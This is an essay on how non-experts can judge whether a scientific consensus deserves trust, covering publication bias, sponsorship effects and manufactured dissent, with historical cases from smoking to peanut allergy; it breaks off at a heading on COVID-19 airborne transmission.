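Alvin Goldman objected that these norms are either too loose or too strict. On a loose reading, creationists who run their own peer-reviewed journals would qualify, and on a strict one, evolutionary biologists who refuse to debate creationists would not. A defender of Longino can answer the charge of looseness with the second norm, since an outsider can check whether a creationist journal has ever withdrawn a claim after geologists criticised it. The charge of strictness is harder to answer, because a norm that obliges scientists to take up every objection gives an advantage to anyone who can pay for objections.

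Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that an expert loses credibility if they keep making a claim after others have refuted it and never address the objections. Suppose someone says there are no fossils of forms between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim. A bystander can see without knowing any biology that the first person hasn't answered the objection. Scientists can reasonably stop debating such a person. Anderson recognises that this test has a limit. If the first person had answered that two of the fossils were reptiles, the bystander would see a proper reply without knowing whether it was true.

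Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson raised a different problem for Longino. A community can permit criticism without anyone making the criticism that matters, so a false view may survive for a long time. An outsider should therefore look for attempts to refute the claim, not just a journal that would have published one.

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, Oreskes gives two reasons for trusting scientists. The first is that they study the world for a living, as plumbers repair pipes, and have a record of success. The second, which is central to her argument, is that they actually scrutinise one another's claims, through peer review, comments at conferences and later attempts to build on published results. She wants the people doing this to be diverse so that no one person's values and biases control the outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research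 for governments, deliberately mixes nationalities, races and genders in its chapter-writing teams.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick challenged this account with individual papers whose findings other researchers couldn't reproduce. According to Moser, Oreskes replied in *Why Trust Science* that understanding comes from a body of work by a diverse and self-critical community, never from a single paper. This is a good answer when a few papers can't be reproduced, but it's less convincing when most papers in a field rely on the same weak method, because the body of work then shares their flaw.

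In earlier work, Oreskes named five signs of a good theory: support from observations, successful predictions, survival of attempts to refute it, convergence of different kinds of evidence, and success in explaining things. Miller objects that consensus then adds no reason to trust a theory, because a theory with all five would deserve trust even if most scientists rejected it. That is true for someone who can check all five, but a person who can check only one, such as whether a forecast came true, still has reason to rely on specialists for the rest.

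### Can a layperson judge the experts?

Anderson thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do so, and she demonstrates this with the case of global warming. Her method has four steps.

1. Check expertise. Active researchers whose findings others in the field rely on carry the most weight, and scientists from distant fields carry little.
2. Check honesty. Warning signs include money from someone with a stake in the answer, a record of fabricating data, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
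3. Check responsibility. A responsible expert answers objections, submits work to peer review and lets others examine the data.
4. Check for consensus among the experts who pass, using surveys, reviews of the literature and reports by scientific academies. Until there is one, the layperson should suspend judgement.

"Easily" is an exaggeration, because few people leave school able to find the right meta-analysis or tell a leading journal from a bad one, and in a new epidemic there may be no review to find. Anderson's best reply is that laypeople needn't detect fraud themselves, because they can look up misconduct that others have exposed. This works for old disputes with a long public record, such as climate change, but much less well for new ones.

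An AI system that can read hundreds of papers should find these checks easier than a layperson would. But part of the fourth step is to look for an opinion that most work in the field states or assumes, and papers that assume a claim have often not tested it. A system that counted them all as support would be counting the same evidence more than once.

### The 95% threshold

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes a single test for claims that will last as long as science does. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He advises outsiders to ignore the direct evidence, and says that no claim that met these criteria has been overturned.

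In the interview *When is a Fact a Fact?* (Bacevic and Vickers), Vickers says that 80% agreement among scientists would be a weak consensus and that agreement never reaches 100%. He trusts a strong consensus because scientists differ in politics, personality and attitude to risk, so it takes a huge amount of evidence to bring nearly all of them to one view. Whether there is a consensus also depends on how the claim is worded. Geologists agree that South America split from Africa some 140 million years ago, but they disagree seriously about why.

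Classical physics is the obvious counterexample, because 19th-century physicists were confident of theories that their successors soon replaced. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, answers that this community was a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and so wasn't diverse enough to count. His answer has some merit. According to Scientific American, Britain's first specialised physics society was only 13 years old when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley searched for the aether, the substance that supposedly carried light.

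Vickers says that he is free to require as much diversity as he likes, because his criteria are meant to be sufficient and not necessary. That is logically sound, but it allows him to exclude any failed consensus by finding the community too uniform. He also suggests that a physics community with more women would have been more cautious, and cites studies of overconfidence, including one on stock trading. Those studies are weak evidence about what physicists would have said about the aether.

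The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspected circular reasoning, in which we judge whether a community is diverse enough by whether its claims last, and judge whether claims will last by how diverse the community is. Vickers's answer to this objection is better. We can confirm some claims in other ways, such as by using satellites to measure the movement of continents, and then check how diverse the communities were that got them right.

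The unbroken record is stronger evidence the more claims have met the criteria and then been seriously tested. Vickers lists 30 examples of established facts. Even if one in twenty such claims eventually failed, a random sample of 30 would contain no failures 21% of the time. Since he excludes 19th-century physics, most of the useful record must come from recent generations, and there has been less time to discover their mistakes.

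The threshold is also hard to measure. Vickers wants an institute to survey scientists regularly. In the meantime, he suggests checking whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences. In 2023 he found that the language model GPT-4 could correctly name the relevant conferences for the extinction of the dinosaurs. But silence at conferences may mean either that the matter is settled or that dissent is dangerous. Vickers can reply that his criteria require an international community, which a single government would struggle to silence. This reply works better for a case like Lysenko's than for pressures that scientists in every country face.

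Vickers's threshold is most useful for recognising the safest claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. It doesn't help with a claim that 85% of specialists accept, and many contested questions are like this.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot see some of what these accounts require, sometimes because it has been hidden on purpose. Readers of the 1956 radiation report saw leading geneticists in agreement, but a unanimous statement does not show what its signatories left out. Comparing the report with what the geneticists wrote under their own names would have been a better check. Published material can at least partly answer the following questions.

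1. Do the people who agree accept the same precise claim, in the same sense?
2. Which separate data sets and methods support it, and would a flaw in one affect the others?
3. Have researchers with different funders, employers, countries and politics reached the same result?
4. What happens to specialists who disagree? Can they publish in the field's main journals and keep their jobs?
5. Do members write the same thing in their own papers as in joint statements?
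6. Have specialists seriously tried to refute the claim, and have its defenders answered the best objections with evidence?
7. Do the dissenters respond to the answers they get, and do they have a common interest that would explain their dissent?
8. What share of the relevant specialists, asked separately, would call the claim an established fact?

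## How can shared incentives produce agreement, and how can one tell?

Researchers who share an incentive can come to agree on a false claim without any of them lying. Even a 1% chance of a distorting incentive means that unanimous agreement loses most of its weight as evidence, so an outsider needs to know how incentives work in practice and what signs they leave.

### Leaving out the failures

If companies or journals leave unwelcome results unpublished, researchers who read the rest honestly will all make the same mistake, even if nobody tries to influence what they think.

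Erick Turner's group measured this in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). Companies that want approval for a new drug must report their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the group could compare the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as a success | Published as it was | Unpublished |
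|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 in 74, or 51%. The drugs' effects also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a published success suggests that a drug works. Suppose that a useless drug would pass one trial in twenty by luck. If journals published every trial accurately, a success would be about ten times as likely for one of these antidepressants as for a useless drug (51% against 5%). But if companies and journals treated the useless drug's failures as they treated the antidepressants' failures, about 81% of its published trials would look like successes, compared with 94% for the antidepressants. The likelihood ratio for a published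 success would then fall from about ten to about 1.2.

Turner's group could not tell whether companies had withheld the results or journals had rejected them. Selective reporting has since declined. In a 2022 update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative ones, up from 11%. The newer drugs had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit.

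Other treatments show a similar pattern. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others, drew on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so a reader who grades each study on its methods would miss the problem.

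### Choosing whom to fund

A sponsor can also shift a whole field by paying researchers who already hold views that suit the sponsor. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and illustrates it with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

Many cardiologists expected that suppressing irregular heartbeats, which set off most heart attacks, would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Companies funded the quick method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should judge such drugs. Soon even researchers without industry money were using the quick method. In 1989 a large randomised trial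 found that the drugs sharply increased deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth recommended much the same method before and after companies began to pay him, so he could truthfully say that the money had not changed his mind. But it did change how much he published and how many people learned his methods.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation of twenty researchers who care only about the truth. The researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time, but each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make it look better, and newcomers tend to copy the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the group much less likely to settle on the truth.

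Public grants for the most productive researchers made this worse. A researcher who runs 60 trials a round and gets company funding for 20 more would pass the grant agency's threshold of 75 and also receive public money. The group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund.

The simulation unrealistically assumes that the company knows from the start whose methods suit it. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023), the company had to learn this from researchers' results, and it could still lead the group to a false conclusion. This was easier when researchers' methods varied more, while awarding grants at random seemed to counteract the effect. The result complicates Miller's case for diversity, since a field with many methods gives a sponsor more to choose from. An outsider should therefore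 ask who paid for a field's standard method to spread, as well as how varied its members are. Neither simulation shows how strong the effect is in any real field.

### Keeping doubts private

Winkle later found that the heart drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. He kept voicing his doubts publicly, but a colleague who saw what happened might well have kept quiet.

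The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) also applies the idea to what people claim to believe. Suppose ten specialists all privately doubt a claim, but each will say so only after enough colleagues have. Two of them need one colleague to speak first, a third needs two, a fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody goes first, so outsiders see unanimous support for a claim that none of the ten believes.

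Then one of the two boldest retires and no longer has anything to lose. Her objection prompts the second person to object, and that prompts the third. Soon all ten have objected, and the consensus has collapsed without any new evidence. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them.

It is hard to know how common this is among scientists, because people who hide their doubts successfully leave no record of them. In one documented case, geneticists concealed their disagreements about radiation in 1956, though they did so to protect their field's authority rather than their jobs.

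### Defending an earlier statement

Officials who have taken a public position may face embarrassment, lawsuits or a loss of trust if they withdraw it. Suppose a health agency issued advice when its staff thought the underlying claim was 70% likely to be true, but would withdraw it only if their confidence fell below 20%. If the advice stays the same for ten years, outsiders learn only that the staff's confidence has not fallen below 20%. Other bodies that repeat the advice may then become reluctant to change it too.

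The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students decided how much more money to give a failing part of a company. They gave it more if they had originally chosen to fund it than if someone else had. Students spending imaginary money are very different from a committee of specialists, but the result suggests that it is useful to check whether the people who last reviewed a position were the ones who first announced it.

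### Manufactured dissent

Selection can also make a settled question look open. Tobacco companies are the best-known users of this method, and *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model of it.

In the model, scientists compare a new treatment with an old one that works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists share their results and update their beliefs until all of them are more than 99% sure that the new treatment is better. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists, but also from a propagandist who passes on real results, but only those that make the new treatment look worse. Policy makers who hear from few scientists often become nearly certain that the new treatment is worse.

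Small studies give the propagandist misleading results to pass on. If a scientist tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that fewer than half will recover, so twenty scientists will produce about five misleading results in each round. With 100 patients per study, the chance falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%, which leaves the propagandist almost nothing to pass on. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policy makers still listen to the same number of them, the others mainly supply the propagandist with more misleading results.

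A propagandist who pays for new research can mislead most by making each study as small as possible. In 1,000 studies with one patient each, the treatment would fail in about 450, and publishing only those would suggest that it never works. But Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results was often more effective. It is also cheaper and harder to detect.

In another version, a journalist replaced the propagandist and reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. A chatbot that cites one study for each side would probably have the same effect on its users.

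The policy makers in this model rather naively treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. Someone who suspected that the results had been selected would ask how many studies were done and what the others found. Asking this also exposes hidden drug trials, so a full register of studies protects against both false agreement and false dispute.

### Do people with opposite incentives reach the same result?

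If people who would profit from different answers give the same one, their incentives can't easily explain the agreement. The Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project is an example. According to Common Dreams (2012), Richard Muller, a physicist and climate sceptic, co-founded it to debunk fears of global warming. Carbon Brief's *New Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project graphs emerge* reported that the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation provided $150,000 of the project's more than $600,000 in funding. The foundation had supported efforts to oppose mainstream climate science. Scientific American noted that a liberal blogger questioned the team's motives before it had released any findings.

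Muller's team found that land was 1.6°F (0.9°C) warmer than in the 1950s. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that this matched the figures from two US government agencies.

Suppose an honest study would find warming 90% of the time if the land had warmed and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so that a finding of warming has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now add a 30% chance that the funding would lead the team to report no warming regardless of the data. This makes a finding of warming 30% less likely whether or not the land has warmed, so the ratio is still 9. If the funding had instead been 30% likely to lead the team to report warming, the ratio would have been about 2.5. A result that goes against the funder's interest is therefore as strong as the same result from an honest study, but no stronger.

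The project was only partly independent of earlier work. According to the California Academy of Sciences, it used the same station data as the earlier groups, but it developed its own statistical methods and included about 39,000 stations, compared with their several thousand. This made it a good check on how others had chosen and analysed the data, but a weaker check on the thermometers. The project also faced pressure to agree with the earlier groups as well as to disagree, since a sceptic who changes his mind gets far more attention than one who doesn't.

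Muller wrote in 2012 that humans had caused almost all of the warming. That is a different claim, and the match between temperature records alone can't support it.

### Does the view change when the funding does?

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. This matters because Oostrom found that companies fund better drugs and test them against weaker rivals, either of which can make a simple comparison of company-funded and other trials misleading.

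Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective in trials its maker sponsored than in other trials of the same drugs. Most of the difference came from which trials were published. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their drugs, though she could check only the features that trials reported. The difference was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

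In one of Oostrom's examples, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in just one of three other trials. With so few trials, a gap at least that large in the maker's favour would appear about 12% of the time even if funding made no difference. An outsider should therefore look for the pattern across many drugs, as Oostrom did, rather than rely on one pair of drugs.

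### Who would gain by overturning it, and what do they say in private?

Agreement is more convincing if someone with the skill and data to refute a claim, such as a rival drug company, would profit from doing so. If the rival would find and publish a real flaw half the time, its failure to do so doubles the odds that the claim is true. This doesn't work for an old drug that makes little money, because no rival would pay for the research. It also doesn't work when a refutation would cost its author more than it earned, as Winkle's findings did.

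What people say when they have less reason to pretend can help show whether incentives produced their agreement. Tobacco companies told the public that the health risks of smoking were an open question while their own research had linked smoking to those risks. Internal documents showing this kind of gap usually emerge only in court, but a survey can measure hidden doubts while protecting the people who hold them. Each specialist tosses a coin in private, answers "I doubt it" on heads and tells the truth on tails. If 130 out of 200 say they doubt the claim, about 100 of those answers are due to heads. The other 30 come from the roughly 100 who told the truth, so about 30% of specialists have doubts, and nobody can tell which ones.

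Both checks help in assessing critics' claim that AI companies warn of human extinction to promote their products. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that most heads of the largest technology companies play down such risks, although they sell AI too. It adds that private and earlier statements by the founders of AI companies suggest that they believe their own warnings. This evidence counts against the simplest version of the accusation, but people can sincerely hold a belief that also serves their interests.

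### Couldn't anyone tell such a story about any group?

One objection is that motives prove nothing about a claim, since a critic can find a motive for every side: climate scientists want grants, sceptics want attention, and regulators want to avoid blame. Holman and Bruner quote a related complaint from scientists who work for industry. These scientists regard suspicion of their results as irrational because they have the same training as academics, often from the same laboratories.

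The objection is right that a motive is not evidence of error. In the simple case where experts either judge independently or give in to pressure, an incentive lowers the likelihood ratio of their agreement towards 1, but never below it. At worst, their agreement provides no evidence, and the outsider must rely on the direct evidence and their prior beliefs.

Agreement could count against a claim only if pressure to accept it were more common when the claim was false. Suppose that ten experts, each right 70% of the time when left alone, face irresistible pressure to accept 5% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Unanimous support is then only about 0.4 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it makes the claim less likely to be true. But a critic who argues this way needs evidence that the pressure follows that pattern, and the existence of a motive doesn't provide any.

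Some incentive stories are better than others. One predicts that reported results will change with the sponsor, and Oostrom's work supports it by showing that they did. The story that climate scientists exaggerated warming to please their funders predicts that a team with different funders would find less warming, and Muller's team did not. A story that fits any result should not change anyone's confidence. As for the complaint from industry scientists, their honesty doesn't settle the matter, because industrial selection can bias a field whose members are all honest.

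### When the people with a motive were right

Heads of AI companies need investors and customers, so they have an incentive to predict rapid progress. A sensible outsider in early 2025 might have trusted superforecasters more, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events and no product to sell.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI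 would solve a mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in its survey for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

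The company leaders may have forecast well because they could see unreleased models and their own spending plans. But someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate whenever progress is rapid. Todd's results can't easily separate these explanations, because many of the forecasts depended on whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He had also argued for rapid progress, though he reports his own misses, including his forecast of a 7% chance of the mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027.

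Discounting the leaders' forecasts in 2025 was still reasonable, but it would have been a mistake to infer from their motives that progress would be slow, or to assume that forecasters without a motive must be right. Someone who gave the leaders' opinions no weight could have looked instead at how quickly test scores were rising.

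## How do the criteria do on past cases?

We can check the eight questions by applying them to disputes whose outcome is now known. An outsider who had asked them at the time would probably have accepted that smoking causes lung cancer and that HIV causes AIDS, and would have doubted Lysenko's biology, the advice to keep peanuts from infants, and the WHO's statement in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. The questions would probably have led to the wrong answer on stomach ulcers.

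Each case needs a date, because the fair test is what someone could have found out by then.

### Smoking and lung cancer, January 1964

In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded from several kinds of evidence that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill had compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and other hospital patients. They considered air pollution from cars, tarred roads and factories as a rival explanation, and cited a 1939 German study that found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer.

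By 1964 there were about two dozen such comparisons. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, pooled them and found that the odds of lung cancer were about 5.4 times as high for smokers. Patients who know their diagnosis may misremember how much they smoked, but seven other studies avoided this by recording people's habits first and then tracking deaths. In those, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. Pathologists had also found more abnormal cells in the airways of heavier smokers, and lung cancer deaths had risen after smoking spread. The animal research was the weak point, since ten attempts to produce lung tumours with tobacco had given negative or uncertain results.

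The strongest incentives favored rejecting the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1960 the tobacco industry's research committee had given scientists about $3.5 million, according to its scientific director in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960). Tobacco's financial importance also influenced Britain's first response to the evidence, according to Berridge's *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection*. The American Tobacco Company produced two studies that found no extra deaths among its workers, but they compared the workers with the general public and didn't record who smoked. The public includes people too ill to work, so this comparison could hide a large effect.

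The Surgeon General chose the committee's ten members from about 150 scientists who had taken no public position, and he let the industry's Tobacco Institute strike out any name it disliked. The committee still found against the industry. But it declined to conclude that smoking causes cancer of the oesophagus or bladder, for which the evidence was weaker, so nobody could have assumed beforehand that it would accept every claim against smoking.

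The statistician R. A. Fisher was the best-known dissenter. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he argued that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. In a German sample, 24% of identical twin pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. When a critic objected that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher replied that 4 of 27 identical pairs raised apart differed in their smoking habits, compared with 5 of 26 raised together. He also pointed out that lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled, which would be surprising if smoke caused the cancer.

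In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that the excess risk was too large for a hidden cause of this kind to explain. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g, and that a share p of smokers and a share q of non-smokers carry it. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

[1 + p(g − 1)] / [1 + q(g − 1)]

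If the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio cannot exceed p/q, however dangerous the gene is. For the ratio to be 10.8, the gene would have to be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 60% of smokers carried it, no more than 5.6% of non-smokers could. Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, but gave no evidence of a difference that large.

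Time trends also counted against Fisher. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains that scientists rejected his idea in the 1950s mainly because lung cancer had increased within a few decades, and genes don't change that fast. Fisher replied that he had never used genes to explain the increase. He added that smoking had grown most among women while lung cancer had grown most among men. This was a fair puzzle, but lung cancer appears decades after people start to smoke, and women had started later than men. By 1964 several studies had also found that risk rose with inhaling.

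Someone who judged dissenters only by how they argued would have rated Fisher highly. He answered objections with new data and said what research would settle the matter. He was also a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, but an outsider had to follow the argument about the size of the effect to see why he was wrong.

In 1957, an outsider would have found it much harder than in 1964 to tell whether experts agreed on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher wrote that year that none of the statisticians he knew considered the matter settled, while a study group with members from four American health organisations declared the link proven beyond reasonable doubt.

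### HIV and AIDS, 2000

By 2000, nearly all specialists had accepted for more than a decade that HIV causes AIDS. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues summarise the evidence in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008). HIV met Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease. In randomised trials, drugs that attack the virus had helped patients and made mothers less likely to infect their babies.

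Peter Duesberg, a prominent virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, an early treatment for HIV. If AZT caused AIDS, patients who took it should have done worse than those who took a placebo, but in the trial that led to its approval they did better. Combinations of three drugs aimed at HIV worked better still, which is hard to explain if the virus is harmless, but Duesberg did not change his view.

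Looking at incentives would have been less reassuring. Drug companies profited from the consensus, and the US government had not renewed Duesberg's main research grant. Anyone who thought a motive and a punished dissenter were enough to dismiss a consensus would have dismissed this one.

President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa did reject it. In 1999 he said that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it, and he later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. He also described the drugs as a Western effort to weaken his country, according to the Harvard School of Public Health. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, which its maker had offered free to protect babies, and obstructed international grants.

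Chigwedere and colleagues estimated the lives lost each year from 2000 to 2005 by multiplying the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died, and the country treated 23% of those in need when it could have treated 50%, which gives 86,400 lives lost. The six years add up to about 334,000 lives. At 6.7 extra years of life per patient, that is 2.2 million years. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with infections that nevirapine could have prevented.

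The weakest input is the share that South Africa could have treated. The total falls to about 227,000 lives if the country could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,000 if it could have reached 70%, as Namibia did. Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate using the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy, as the standard. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her result as 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates cover different years and use different standards, so their agreement is partial support. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* also gives a figure of 330,000, but this is the earlier calculation, not a third estimate.

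### Lysenko's biology, August 1948

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko denied that genes exist and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. At a meeting of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in August 1948, 48 of the 56 speakers sided with him or did not defend genetics. In his closing speech, he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted immediately, and four of the other five did so later, according to Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*.

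Lysenko's record was poor. In the early 1930s he promised large harvests from seeds chilled before sowing, but by 1935 the method had proved laborious and sometimes harmful. In 1948 he promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when ordinary fields yielded 700 to 800.

The penalties for dissent were severe. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, Lysenko's best-known opponent, died in prison in 1943. In autumn 1948 alone, universities dismissed 127 teachers. Vavilov's brother Sergei, who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

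No outsider could read that diary, but the authorities printed 200,000 copies of the record of the meeting, including the announcement that the Party had approved the result. Most Western geneticists rejected Lysenko's claims. Several Eastern Bloc countries adopted them, but those countries were following Moscow, so their agreement added no independent support.

This is the easiest of the six cases, but someone with less information could still have got it wrong. Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s, partly because they were unsure what had happened at the meeting. Soviet scientists spoke more freely after Stalin's death, and in 1955 more than 300 of them signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance.

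### Acid, stress and stomach ulcers, 1980

In 1980 doctors generally believed that stomach acid caused most peptic ulcers and that stress contributed. We now know that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most of them. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) shows that the belief had a good deal of evidence behind it. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt had demonstrated that high acidity could produce ulcers on its own. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion was the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Two researchers had blamed bacteria early in the century, but others couldn't reproduce their results. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings.

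An outsider would have seen experiments, successful treatments and a rival theory that had failed its tests. Nobody was threatening dissenters. Companies that sold acid-reducing drugs had an interest in the theory, but the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" dated from 1910, long before those drugs existed. I think a careful outsider would have accepted the consensus.

There were two clues. First, the treatments showed that ulcers need acid but not what starts them, just as a drug that lowers a fever doesn't show what caused the fever. Second, Palmer's stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Freedberg and Barron had warned about this method in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited. A system that had read all these papers might have noticed the problem, but a person would have had to follow that one citation among thousands without knowing that it mattered.

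By then hardly anyone was looking for bacteria. Radomski and colleagues searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Specialists agreed that healthy stomachs were sterile, but few had tested this. When bacteria did turn up, researchers assumed the ulcer had come first.

The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that *H. pylori* caused ulcers. In the popular version, which *Publish or perish* repeats, nobody believed them until Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and became ill. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* also describes great scepticism, but says acceptance came within a few years. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

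Ten years was a reasonable time. In 1984 Marshall and Warren had mainly a correlation, and the bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged. Marshall's experiment on himself involved only one person and produced an inflamed stomach, not an ulcer. Doctors needed years of trials to show that ulcers stayed away once antibiotics had cleared the infection. A profession that gave up established theories whenever someone found a correlation would give up many correct ones. But this doesn't justify the thirty years before 1984, when hardly anyone checked.

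### Keeping peanuts from infants, 2000

In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that infants from families prone to allergies should avoid peanuts until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* says that concern about rising rates of peanut allergy prompted the guidance. No randomised trial had shown that avoidance helped. Both bodies lacked this evidence and reasoned in the same way, so their agreement was worth little more than one opinion.

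Neither body had an obvious financial motive. Fear of blame probably mattered more, since officials who recommended peanuts could expect criticism if a child had a severe reaction, while nobody would trace an allergy to a food the child had never eaten. There was also little organised dissent to examine. An outsider who asked which studies supported the advice would have learned that it was a precaution, but might well have followed it because it seemed safe.

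In the mid-2000s British researchers noticed that peanut allergy was more common among Jewish children in the UK than among Jewish children in Israel. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* puts the difference at tenfold. British families typically avoided peanuts, while Israeli infants often ate Bamba, a peanut snack, according to *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*. This was only a correlation, but it conflicted with the advice to avoid peanuts. British officials withdrew that advice in 2009 for lack of evidence.

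The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial, published in 2015, enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. It randomly assigned them to eat peanut products at least three times a week or to avoid them. By age five, 17.2% of the avoiders were allergic to peanuts, compared with 3.2% of the eaters. According to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a joint statement by professional bodies, about seven infants had to eat peanuts to prevent one allergy. The trial excluded 76 children whose skin tests suggested that they might already be allergic, so it doesn't show that early peanuts are safe for such children.

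### COVID-19 in the air, March 2020

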